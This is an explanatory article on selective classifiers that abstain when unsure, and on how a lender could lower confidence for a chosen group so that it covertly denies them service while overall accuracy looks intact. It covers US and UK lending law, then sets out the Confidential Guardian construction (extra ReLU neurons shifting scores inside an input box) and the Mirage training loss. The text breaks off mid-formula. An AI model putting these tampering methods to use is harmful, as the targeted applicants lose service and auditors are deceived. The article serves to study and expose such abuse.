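# Manipulating a classifier's option to abstain in order to deny service covertly to chosen groups

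## How a classifier decides when not to answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a loan application "repays" or "defaults", or a scan "benign" or "malignant". A selective classifier, also called a classifier with a reject option, predicts only when its confidence is high. When its confidence is low, it abstains, and the case goes to a fallback such as human review. This arrangement suits medicine, lending and driverless cars, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a delay.

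Someone who controls a classifier's confidence score can also use abstention to deny service to chosen people. They lower the score for those people, so that the model abstains although it would have classified them correctly. The model's predictions stay as accurate as before, and the refusal looks like caution. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) say in *Confidential Guardian* that they are the first to point out this danger. Their example is a lender that wants to get rid of certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a convoluted review, so the regulator sees few rejections.

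### The prediction rule

Most modern classifiers output more than a label. For each case they give a probability for every class, and the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a lender's model has three classes: the borrower pays on time, pays late or defaults. For one applicant it gives 0.72, 0.20 and 0.08. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here "pays on time", and that highest probability, 0.72, is the usual confidence score. Write $x$ for the case, $\hat y(x)$ for the predicted class, $s(x)$ for the confidence score and $\tau$ for the threshold. The rule is then

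$$
\text{output}(x)=\begin{cases}\hat y(x) & \text{if } s(x)\ge \tau,\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } s(x)<\tau.\end{cases}
$$

With τ at 0.70 this applicant gets a prediction. With τ at 0.80 the model abstains.

Papers write the rule in different ways. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the rule as written above. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues instead put the threshold on an uncertainty score, one minus the highest probability, and have the model predict when that score is below τ. A threshold of 0.30 in their formula is equivalent to 0.70 in the one above. Here τ always means the confidence below which the model abstains.

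Other scores include how far several separately trained models agree and how close a case lies to the training data. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) point out in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that the score need not be a probability, since it only has to rank the cases. Some models have no threshold to inspect because their makers added "I don't know" to the possible answers and trained the model on when to give that answer. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, keep that learned answer separate from a threshold that the model's user applies afterwards. The threshold is the simpler mechanism, and most of the work on manipulated abstention concerns it.

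*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), gives two legitimate reasons for a model to abstain: ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when the available data cannot settle the answer. For example, two loan applicants may have the same income, debts and history, yet only one repays, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. Ambiguity also arises when the model is too simple for the pattern it has to learn. A case is novel when it resembles nothing in the training data, perhaps because a sensor broke or the population changed. The highest class probability is a much better guide to ambiguity than to novelty. A model trained only to tell classes apart learns little about which cases are common, and it can be very confident about an input unlike any in its training data.

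### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of cases that get a prediction. Selective risk is the error rate on those cases, and selective accuracy is one minus the selective risk. For $N$ cases with true classes $y_i$,

$$
\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad
\text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge\tau \text{ and } \hat y(x_i)\ne y_i\}}{\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge\tau\}}.
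$$

The table lists ten past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, from the most to the least confident prediction. The last two columns give coverage and selective risk when τ equals the confidence in that row, so that the classifier makes a prediction for that applicant and everyone above.

| Applicant | Confidence | Prediction correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | yes | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
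| 2 | 0.95 | yes | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.92 | yes | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | yes | 40% | 0/4 = 0% |
| 5 | 0.83 | no | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.77 | yes | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 0.72 | yes | 70% | 1/7 = 14% |
| 8 | 0.61 | no | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.49 | yes | 90% | 2/9 = 22% |
| 10 | 0.41 | no | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

If the model must answer everyone, it gets three of the ten applicants wrong. At τ = 0.70 it answers seven and gets one wrong. It would have been right about applicant 9, one of the three it leaves out, but neither coverage nor selective risk measures that. Both can also be computed for a single group. If applicants 1, 8, 9 and 10 live in one district, that district's coverage at τ = 0.70 is one in four, while everyone from elsewhere gets an answer.

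Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. It usually rises to the right, since a model that answers more cases must take on harder ones, but it need not rise at every step. Here a stricter threshold sometimes makes matters worse: moving τ from 0.70 to 0.80 throws out two correct predictions, keeps the wrong one about applicant 5, and lifts the selective risk from 14% to 20%. The average height of the curve serves as a one-number summary, about 13% in this example. A perfect order would place the three wrong predictions last, and the lender could then answer seven people without a single error. (The distance between a real curve and that ideal is the selective-classification gap.)

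Real models trade coverage for accuracy in much the same way. Galil and El-Yaniv plot this trade-off for an image classifier whose error rate falls from about 5% on all images to about 0.5% when it rejects the fifth it is least confident about. Allahyar and colleagues report that GLiDE, a model that picks one answer from a list of options, is right 81.5% of the time when it answers everything. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps 67.9% of its answers, and 95.0% of those are right. At 0.9, it keeps 56.0%, of which 97.4% are right.

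### Where the threshold comes from

C. K. Chow, who worked on the automatic recognition of printed characters, studied the reject option in 1957 and derived the best rejection rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and a fixed amount $c$ for a rejection. If the highest class probability is $s$, the average loss from answering is $1-s$. The classifier should therefore answer exactly when $1-s\le c$, that is, when $s\ge 1-c$, so the threshold is $\tau=1-c$. A lender for whom a manual review costs 0.3 times as much as a wrong prediction should set $\tau$ at 0.70.

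No other rule achieves the same error rate as Chow's with fewer abstentions, provided that the probabilities it uses are the true ones, as Chow assumed. A lender has only a trained model's estimates. If those are wrong, by accident or by design, the guarantee no longer holds, though the rule looks the same from outside.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, introduced much of the subject's present vocabulary. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that selects, and they focus on the trade-off between risk and coverage. Their results concern an idealised setting in which some candidate classifier labels every case correctly. A learner can then avoid all errors by keeping every candidate that fits the training data and answering only where they all agree. If the number of candidates is finite,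 the share of rejected cases shrinks towards zero as the training data grows. This is not guaranteed in general when there are infinitely many candidates, and they construct a case with linear classifiers in which the learner has to reject everything. They also remark that this optimal rule does not come from thresholding a confidence score, which they call a commonly used heuristic.

### Ranking and calibration

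A confidence score can be good in two quite separate ways.

The score ranks the cases, and the lowest-ranked are rejected first. Once the operator has fixed the coverage, only this ranking matters. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) states that the performance of a thresholded score comes down to how well it ranks inputs by likely correctness. Squaring every confidence in the ten-loan example gives scores of 0.94, 0.90, 0.85, 0.77, 0.69, 0.59, 0.52, 0.37, 0.24 and 0.17. If the lender leaves τ at 0.70, only four applicants get an answer, down from seven. If it lowers τ to 0.50 to restore the old coverage, the same seven people get answers as before. Any rescaling that keeps the order of all cases rejects the same cases at a given coverage, so it leaves the risk–coverage curve unchanged.

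Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses the weather forecast as its illustration: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. For the confidence score of a classifier, perfect calibration means

$$
\Pr\big(\hat y(x)=y \,\big|\, s(x)=t\big)=t\quad\text{for every confidence level } t.
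$$

The condition applies to the average over all cases that share a confidence level and does not guarantee anything about an individual case or group among them.

Either property can occur without the other. Suppose the lender's model gives all ten applicants a confidence of 0.70, its average accuracy. It is then perfectly calibrated on these ten but doesn't rank them, so any threshold lets through all of them or none. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) makes the same point with a system that predicts the overall class frequencies for every input. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the reverse case, a model that scores every positive example slightly above 0.5 and every negative one slightly below. This model separates the two classes perfectly, but its scores are nearly useless as probabilities.

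Repairing calibration does not necessarily improve the choice of which cases get an answer. The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores by one constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two classes, this keeps the order of cases by confidence. With three or more, it can change the order of a few. For example, suppose one case has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27. The first has the higher confidence, but at a temperature of 0.5 their top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.59, so the second ranks higher.

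Such swaps seem to matter little in practice. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three image classifiers of different sizes, and it consistently improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most, because averaging reorders the cases. They also warn against histogram binning, which corrects confidence by giving every case in a band the same new score. This creates ties, which a threshold can split only by chance.

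### Measuring calibration

The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An auditor sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with the bin sizes as weights:

$$
\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|,
$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, acc(b) their accuracy and conf(b) their average confidence. In bins of width 0.2, the ten loans fill three:

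- From 0.8 to 1.0 there are five applicants, with average confidence 0.91 and accuracy 4/5 = 0.80. The gap is 0.11.
- From 0.6 up to 0.8 there are three, with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 2/3, or about 0.67. The gap is 0.03.
- From 0.4 up to 0.6 there are two, with average confidence 0.45 and accuracy 1/2 = 0.50. The gap is 0.05.

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

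The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the model's overconfidence in the top bin and its underconfidence in the bottom bin both add to the total. Anyone checking whether a model owner has deliberately lowered the model's confidence needs to know the sign. The result also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin for all ten loans, the opposite errors would partly cancel and the total would be 5.5%. Ten cases are far too few for a real audit, since one different outcome in the bottom bin would change its accuracy by half.

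A reliability diagram shows how calibration varies across bins, which the single number does not. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes it as a plot of accuracy against confidence for each bin, on which a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The model is overconfident in bins below the diagonal and underconfident in bins above it. The loans give the points (0.91, 0.80), (0.70, 0.67) and (0.45, 0.50), the first two below the diagonal and the third slightly above it. The paper also describes the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, here 0.11.

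Current models can be well calibrated, so an auditor has reason to ask about a large gap between confidence and accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. GLiDE has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.0% overall, but its ECE by subject area ranges from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on knowledge tasks, with no sign of tampering. Poor calibration in one region may therefore have an innocent cause.

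### Who can influence the score, and what follows an abstention

Three parties can change a classifier's confidence score. The model owner, the institution that trains and runs the model, has the most control because it chooses the training data, the training objective, the score and the threshold. A supplier of data or ready-made model weights can shape the score before the owner runs the model. A person who submits inputs can also affect it, since Galil and El-Yaniv showed that tiny changes to an image can shift a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues mainly consider an attack by the owner, who needs no access to anyone else's system.

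The model does not determine what happens after it abstains. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) lists a human expert, a more powerful model and the collection of more data as the usual next steps, and gives the example of a loan model that passes borderline applicants to an analyst. An abstention can lead to a fairer decision after an hour's wait, to weeks of paperwork, or to no decision at all. Neither coverage nor selective risk distinguishes these outcomes. The operator sets Chow's cost of a rejection, so it includes the applicant's lost time only if the operator decides to count it.

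## When withholding an answer amounts to denying a service

A lender can make the fallback review so slow or demanding that it works as a refusal. In the loan scenario that Rabanser and colleagues describe, some applicants marked "uncertain" give up during the review and are not counted as rejections. The lender still has the model's accurate predictions for these applicants, so it knows which of them were likely to repay.

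The lender in this scenario is hypothetical. Such manipulation is hard to tell from ordinary caution, because a classifier that no one has manipulated may also send one group to review more often than another.

### Five conditions

From here on, "covert denial of service by abstention" means a case that meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone causes the abstentions.
2. That person or institution chooses the target group.
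3. The model could have predicted well for the target group.
4. The usual overall figures, such as accuracy and coverage, stay good.
5. The fallback leaves people in the group worse off than a prediction would have.

Selective classifiers can abstain more often for some groups than for others without anyone intending it. Such a disparity may be unfair or even unlawful, but it is not a scheme to deny service.

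Someone might also cause abstentions without choosing who is affected. A bank that makes its model abstain on half of all applicants provides poor service, but it isn't singling anyone out. The chosen group need not be one that discrimination law protects, and could be people in one occupation or customers who once complained.

An abstention is legitimate if the model could not have predicted well for the group. This condition is the hardest to check, because the model owner controls the evidence. The released confidence score is not reliable evidence, because the owner may have lowered it. The right comparison is with the model that the same owner could have trained on the same data without interfering. In the earlier example of ten past loans, the threshold τ is 0.70. Applicant 1 had a correct prediction with a confidence of 0.97. If the lender lowers that score to 0.65, it withholds an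 answer that the model was well able to give. Applicant 10 had a wrong prediction with a confidence of 0.41, so abstaining prevented an error. Applicant 9 had a correct prediction, but the confidence was only 0.49 without any tampering. Because a model can withhold a correct prediction without interference, the condition has to concern accuracy across the whole group.

A denial that visibly worsens the overall figures may still be deliberate, but it is no longer covert. If a lender's coverage suddenly halves, its own managers will want an explanation before any regulator asks for one.

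The last condition depends on what each person would otherwise have received. An applicant whom the model would have refused may welcome a review. The creditworthy members of the group, whom the model would have approved at once, lose the most. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal study of abstention in British lending and sentencing, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe how such applicants at a bank face a longer wait and a decision that depends on which loan officer handles the file. The officer also decides without the model's prediction, which they argue is a loss because even an uncertain prediction can help someone decide a marginal case more accurately.

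### Hard cases

A group's data may really be noisier. Sargeant and colleagues point out that past discrimination can leave some borrowers with thin or patchy credit histories, and a model trained on those histories will be less certain about them. This is not covert denial, because nobody lowered the scores and the model could not have done much better. Part of the uncertainty may be repairable, however. A model can be badly calibrated for one group while looking well calibrated overall, and Sargeant and colleagues treat that as a modelling failure that the lender could correct. It seems fair to hold the owner responsible only for uncertainty it could have avoided with the data it already had, since otherwise every lender that declined to buy more data would count as an attacker. An owner who discards one group's records to make the model unsure about that group is responsible by this standard.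 Real noise also helps hide any doubt the owner adds, so a single group can show honest and induced uncertainty at once.

Raising the threshold for every applicant is usually as neutral as it looks, but the effect can fall entirely on one group. In the ten-loan example, applicants 1, 8, 9 and 10 live in one district. Raising τ from 0.45 to 0.70 withholds answers from only applicants 8 and 9. It also cuts the selective risk from 22% to 14%, which is a good reason to raise it. But a lender who wanted to deny service to the district could have chosen the same threshold. The two cases differ in the lender's reason and in the accuracy of the withheld predictions. Here one of the two withheld predictions was correct, which is weak evidence either way.

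An operator may also abstain to stop people from gaming the model. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) treats this as a game with two moves. The operator first announces a classifier and a rule for abstaining. Each applicant then decides whether to make their features look better than they are, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. A favourable decision is worth 1 to the applicant, and a refusal or an abstention is worth 0. This can be called "strategic abstention", because the operator abstains to influence applicants' behaviour and not simply because a particular answer is doubtful.

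In their worked example, each applicant has a true quality $x$, spread evenly between −2 and 2, and deserves approval if $x$ is above 0. The model abstains when the observed quality is within a distance $T$ of 0. An applicant loses $d^2$ by faking an improvement of size $d$ and gains 1 from approval, so nobody benefits from faking more than 1. Each error adds 1 to the operator's loss, and each abstention adds 0.4. Without abstention, everyone between −1 and 0 fakes a quality of 0, and the model wrongly approves a quarter of all applicants. The operator's best choice is $T=1$. The same people would then have to fake a quality of 1, and would lose more than they gained from approval. They therefore fake nothing, the model abstains on them, and the operator's average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

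Qualified applicants bear part of the burden of this improvement. Anyone between 0 and 1 deserves approval and would get it without exaggerating if the model always answered. Under the new rule they must either exaggerate too or go without an answer, and exaggerating takes away, on average, a third of what approval is worth to them. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that an operator who abstains optimally never does worse than one who cannot abstain, because abstaining optimally includes the option of never abstaining, but this result concerns only the operator's losses.

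Abstaining near the decision boundary to deter applicants from exaggerating is not covert denial, because the operator announces the rule in advance and applies it to everyone near the boundary. Unqualified applicants who get no answer are no worse off than if they had been correctly refused. It would be different if a lender decided that people from one district tend to exaggerate and widened the abstention band only for them. Honest applicants from that district would then lose answers that the model could have given correctly, and the lender could easily use deterrence as an excuse.

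People sometimes fare better with the human fallback than with the model. If an analyst reviews each "uncertain" file within the hour and approves borrowers whom the model would have rejected, the group gains, whatever the owner intended. In sentencing, as Sargeant and colleagues note, a judge deciding without a risk score is the constitutional baseline, so it would be odd to call that a denial of service.

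Sargeant and colleagues doubt that human judgement is generally an improvement. They cite a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most human overrides of an algorithm were no better than random, while a small minority of decision-makers beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They present this as evidence about lenders, but the people in the study were judges deciding on bail, and overriding a recommendation is a different task from deciding without one. The evidence that a bank's reviewers do worse than its model is therefore weaker than it appears. In any case, whether withholding an answer amounts to denying a service can change while the model stays the same, because an hour's wait may become six weeks if the bank lays off half its analysts.

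The last hard case is an owner who notices an accidental disparity in abstentions and leaves it in place. It seems better to treat the owner as causing the abstentions once it knows of them, could easily fix them, and keeps them because of whom they affect. A strict reading of the definition would exclude this case because nobody caused the abstentions, but it would also let an owner deny service to a group by waiting for a disparity to appear instead of tampering with the classifier. An owner who is merely slow or indifferent is guilty of negligence rather than of denying service.

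UK law already places some duty on public bodies to check for bias. In the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues add that private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

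### Lending law in the United States

The lender in the scenario hopes that regulators will look only for refusals, but the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids a creditor to discriminate "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction". The forbidden grounds include race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Handling an application is surely an aspect of the transaction. A lender that sends people to extra review because of their race should therefore have a case to answer, even if it eventually lends to all of them. Targeting people by occupation or district is outside the list unless either is a proxy for something on it.

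Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, limits how long a lender can keep an applicant waiting. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the notice rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, an application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. The lender then has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If something is missing, the lender must either act on the application within 30 days or send a notice of incompleteness, according to NAFCU, a credit union trade association. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* lists the contents of that notice: the information the lender needs, a reasonable period for providing it, and a warning that the lender will otherwise stop considering the application. A lender that already has enough data to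 decide cannot refuse someone and give "incomplete application" as the reason.

These rules make it hard for a lender to defend leaving an applicant marked "uncertain" indefinitely, because a model's low confidence doesn't mean a document is missing. A lender might reply that it normally considers the extra papers it wants from uncertain applicants, so the 30 days have not started. But the definition of completeness that NAFCU quotes refers to what the creditor "regularly obtains and considers" for the amount and type of credit. This ties completeness more to the loan than to the borrower, which counts against a lender that makes extra demands of only one group.

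The commentary also covers an arrangement much like a reject option, in which a credit score neither approves nor denies an applicant but falls into what the CFPB calls a "gray band", and a person then reviews the file and refuses. The lender must give reasons from both stages. The reasons must be factors it actually scored or reviewed, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. "The model was uncertain" hardly names a factor in the applicant's record. If the lender had lowered the score of everyone in a certain occupation, it would arguably have to mention the occupation in an accurate notice. But it would not have to explain how or why the occupation counted against the applicant, so even an accurate notice would not reveal the tampering.

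When an applicant expressly withdraws, the lender does not have to send a notice, although it must still keep its records. A lender could use this gap to deny credit covertly, because an applicant it has worn down may well withdraw without ever receiving a refusal or a statement of reasons.

Until 2026, a claimant under Regulation B did not have to prove that a lender meant to discriminate. The regulation recognised disparate impact, meaning liability for a practice that is neutral on its face but harms a protected group more. Under the old wording, quoted in Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, such a practice was lawful only if it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. An abstention rule that sent one group to review far more often would have been an obvious candidate for a disparate-impact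 claim. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, removed the test and states that ECOA does not authorise such claims.

Deliberately lowering a classifier's confidence for a group because of race or religion remains unlawful under the new rule, since that is intentional discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's summary, notes that intentional discrimination through a proxy is also still unlawful. But claimants now have to prove intent, and the proof would probably be in the lender's training code or internal messages. Statistics on which applicants were sent to review could still support a claim of intent, but they are no longer enough on their own for a claim under this regulation. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports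 that the agency told Congress it was now looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, but a lender that disguises denials as caution will leave little such evidence.

The final rule also narrowed the ban on discouragement. The old text prohibited any oral or written statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, "from making or pursuing an application". A claimant could have argued that burdensome demands sent only to one group discouraged its members from pursuing their applications. The new version covers statements of an intent to discriminate, and a request for three more years of bank statements expresses no such intent.

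It is uncertain whether the new rule will survive. The CFPB relies on the text of ECOA, which lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other discrimination statutes. The old test relied on legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two nonprofit organisations and two consultancies sued in Washington in May. They argue in their complaint (NFHA, 2026) that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. They also dispute the appointment of the agency's acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston on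 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Other laws still allow claims based on effects. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows them. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has also adopted a disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A borrower's chance of challenging an "uncertain" label without proving intent therefore depends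 on the kind of loan and the state.

### Equality law in the United Kingdom

British law still allows the claim that Regulation B dropped, and calls it indirect discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues apply it to abstention, though they mainly discuss uneven uncertainty that nobody planned. Under the Equality Act 2010, the claimant first identifies a provision, criterion or practice that applies to everyone, such as the abstention threshold. The claimant then shows that it puts people who share a protected characteristic, and the claimant personally, at a particular disadvantage. Sargeant and colleagues argue that being diverted into a slower and less consistent process is enough of a disadvantage, even if the claimant did not lose the loan.

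The lender can still escape liability by showing that the threshold is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing wrong decisions is a plausible aim, but the lender has to show that sending uncertain cases to unaided reviewers reduces them, and that no less discriminatory measure would achieve the same aim. It could have recalibrated the model or set thresholds by group. It could also have shown the reviewer the prediction with a warning, which Sargeant and colleagues call selective friction and prefer on legal grounds. If the lender induced the uncertainty, this defence should fail, because abstaining on predictions that would have been right does not reduce errors. But a court would first have to know that the lender had induced it.

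Direct discrimination is harder to prove than indirect discrimination, since the claimant must show less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic. Once that is shown, however, the lender cannot argue that the treatment was justified, apart from narrow statutory exceptions. Sargeant and colleagues think a confidence threshold set in good faith is unlikely to qualify as direct discrimination, because a model's uncertainty reflects data quality, sample size and model fit, and is too loosely linked to any one group. That reasoning doesn't apply to a lender that deliberately lowers confidence for people of one religion, since religion is then the reason for the treatment. A lender that targets a postcode has more room to contest the claim, because UK courts have generally looked for an exact correspondence between a proxy and the protected characteristic.

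Selective friction would also make the loan scenario harder to carry out. A reviewer who sees "likely to repay, low confidence" on file after file, and later sees that these borrowers do repay, might notice that something is wrong. Under abstention, the reviewer never sees the prediction. But the warning can also do harm. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about a lender who refuses an applicant the model favours, because the lender dislikes either uncertainty or the applicant. They also assume that nobody has manipulated the uncertainty estimates, so their proposal does not protect against an owner who has.

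### Data protection and the right to a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts, with three exceptions, decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It offers little help against abstention, because the lender in the scenario does not let the machine decide alone but sends the applicant to a human, which is the remedy that data protection law usually provides.

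The EU's Court of Justice has read the article broadly. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that automatically producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, an "uncertain" flag might count as a decision if the reviewer does little more than follow it. This would extend the ruling, which concerned a score for the likelihood of repayment, not a flag that triggers a review. According to Sargeant and colleagues, the Court also interprets the Article 15 right to information about automated decisions as requiring an explanation complete enough for a person to check the accuracy of the decision and the link between the method and the result. An applicant with that right could at least ask why the model was unsure.

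The UK has moved away from this position. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, solely automated decisions are lawful by default unless they rely on special categories of personal data, such as health or ethnicity. Applicants keep safeguards, including the right to contest the decision and to ask for human intervention. These safeguards apply only where no human had a meaningful part in the decision, and the Act leaves it to the government to define "meaningful". Sargeant and colleagues see an incentive to add token reviewers, since doing so may take the decision outside the safeguards. In the loan scenario, the reviewer would help the lender by slowing the applicant down and making the process look less automated.

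They recommend that lenders log the model's uncertainty for each case, whether it triggered an intervention, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with the prediction. The log would help show that one group went to review more often and that reviewers treated it worse. But for uncertainty, it would record only the model's figure, even if the lender had lowered it.

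## How a model owner can make chosen people look uncertain

A lender could mark someone "uncertain" by falsifying the record, writing 0.40 where the model computed 0.97, but anyone who reran the model on the same application would get the original figure. The deception is much harder to expose if the model itself produces the low figure. Rabanser and colleagues prove that an owner can build such a model by adding neurons to a finished network to change its confidence in a chosen region of inputs. They also describe Mirage, a training method that does this and is easier to use in practice, and test it on five datasets.

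### Adding neurons to a finished network

A neural network gives each class a raw score, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$ for case $x$, the probability of that class is

$$
p_j(x)=\frac{e^{z_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}.
$$

Adding a fixed amount to a class's score multiplies its weight in this formula by a fixed factor. For example, adding 0.69 doubles the weight, which lowers the other classes' probabilities.

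The proof concerns a region shaped like a box. The owner picks some input features and sets a lower and an upper bound for each, such as ages from 25 to 35 and credit scores from 500 to 600. Lemma 4.1 of the paper states that the owner can turn any feed-forward network, meaning one whose signals pass through the layers in a single direction, into a network with the scores

$$
z'(x)=\begin{cases}z(x)+v & \text{if } x \text{ is in the box},\\ z(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
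$$

Here $v$ is a list of fixed amounts the owner chooses, one for each class. The lemma requires these amounts to be zero or more, but the owner can still get the effect of lowering one class by raising all the others equally, because adding the same amount to every class leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Rabanser and colleagues prove the lemma by constructing the extra neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU(u), which equals u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Take one feature $x_i$ with bounds $a$ and $b$, and a small width $\delta$. In simplified form, the first neurons compute

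$$
\text{lower}=\text{ReLU}(x_i-a)-\text{ReLU}(x_i-a-\delta),\qquad
\text{upper}=\text{ReLU}(b-x_i)-\text{ReLU}(b-x_i-\delta).
$$

The first quantity rises from 0 to δ just above the lower bound and stays there. The second stays at δ until just below the upper bound, then falls to 0. Another neuron computes ReLU(lower + upper − δ), which is δ well inside the bounds and 0 outside them. With credit scores from 500 to 600 and δ = 1, a score of 550 gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a score of 650 gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A box with several features needs one detector per feature, and the network must combine them so that the signal appears only when every feature is within its bounds. The remaining layers carry the signal to the output, where the final weights scale it to the amounts in $v$.

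The lemma is slightly too strong. The output of such a network is continuous, so the addition has to build up over a thin strip at the edge of the box. In the example, a credit score of 599.5 gives a signal of 0.5 and therefore half the addition. This hardly matters in practice, because the owner can make the strip too thin to contain any real applicant.

The more serious limit is that everyone in the box gets the same addition to their scores. Suppose the lender's three-class model assesses four people in the target group. A, B and C would pay on time, and D would default. The owner raises the scores for "pays late" and "defaults" by the same amount, first by 0.69, which doubles their weights, and then by 2.71, which multiplies them by 15.

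| Applicant | Probabilities before (on time, late, default) | Prediction before | After adding 0.69 | After adding 2.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | on time, 0.97 | on time, 0.94 | on time, 0.68 |
| B | 0.72, 0.20, 0.08 | on time, 0.72 | on time, 0.56 | late, 0.61 |
| C | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | on time, 0.50 | late, 0.53 | late, 0.75 |
| D | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | default, 0.80 | default, 0.84 | default, 0.88 |

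With τ at 0.70, the small addition makes the model abstain on B but not on A. The large addition makes it abstain on A as well, but it also changes B's predicted class and gives C a wrong answer with enough confidence to be released. D's confidence rises in both cases because the owner added to the class the model already favoured.

The lemma therefore guarantees unchanged accuracy only outside the box. An owner could divide the box into many smaller ones and choose a different $v$ for each, but each further division requires more neurons. Rabanser and colleagues call the method cumbersome for this reason. The owner must also define the box in terms of the raw inputs. That is easy with a loan form, which has fields for age and credit score, but no range of pixel values picks out photographs of white men.

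### Mirage

Mirage changes the training instead. In the experiments, the owner first trains an ordinary classifier on all the data and calibrates it with temperature scaling. It then trains the model further with a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, that has one form for the target group and another for everyone else. For a training example $x$ whose true class is $y$, the loss is

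$$
\text{loss}(x,y)=\begin{cases}-\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is outside the target group},\\ \text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,t_\varepsilon\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the target group.}\end{cases}
$$

The first line is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It falls towards zero as the probability of the true class approaches one, so it rewards confident correct answers. The second line uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL}(p\|t)=\sum_j p_j\log(p_j/t_j)$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It pulls the model's output towards a target distribution $t_\varepsilon$:

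$$
t_\varepsilon(j)=\begin{cases}\varepsilon+\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } j=y,\\[6pt] \dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{C} & \text{if } j\ne y.\end{cases}
$$

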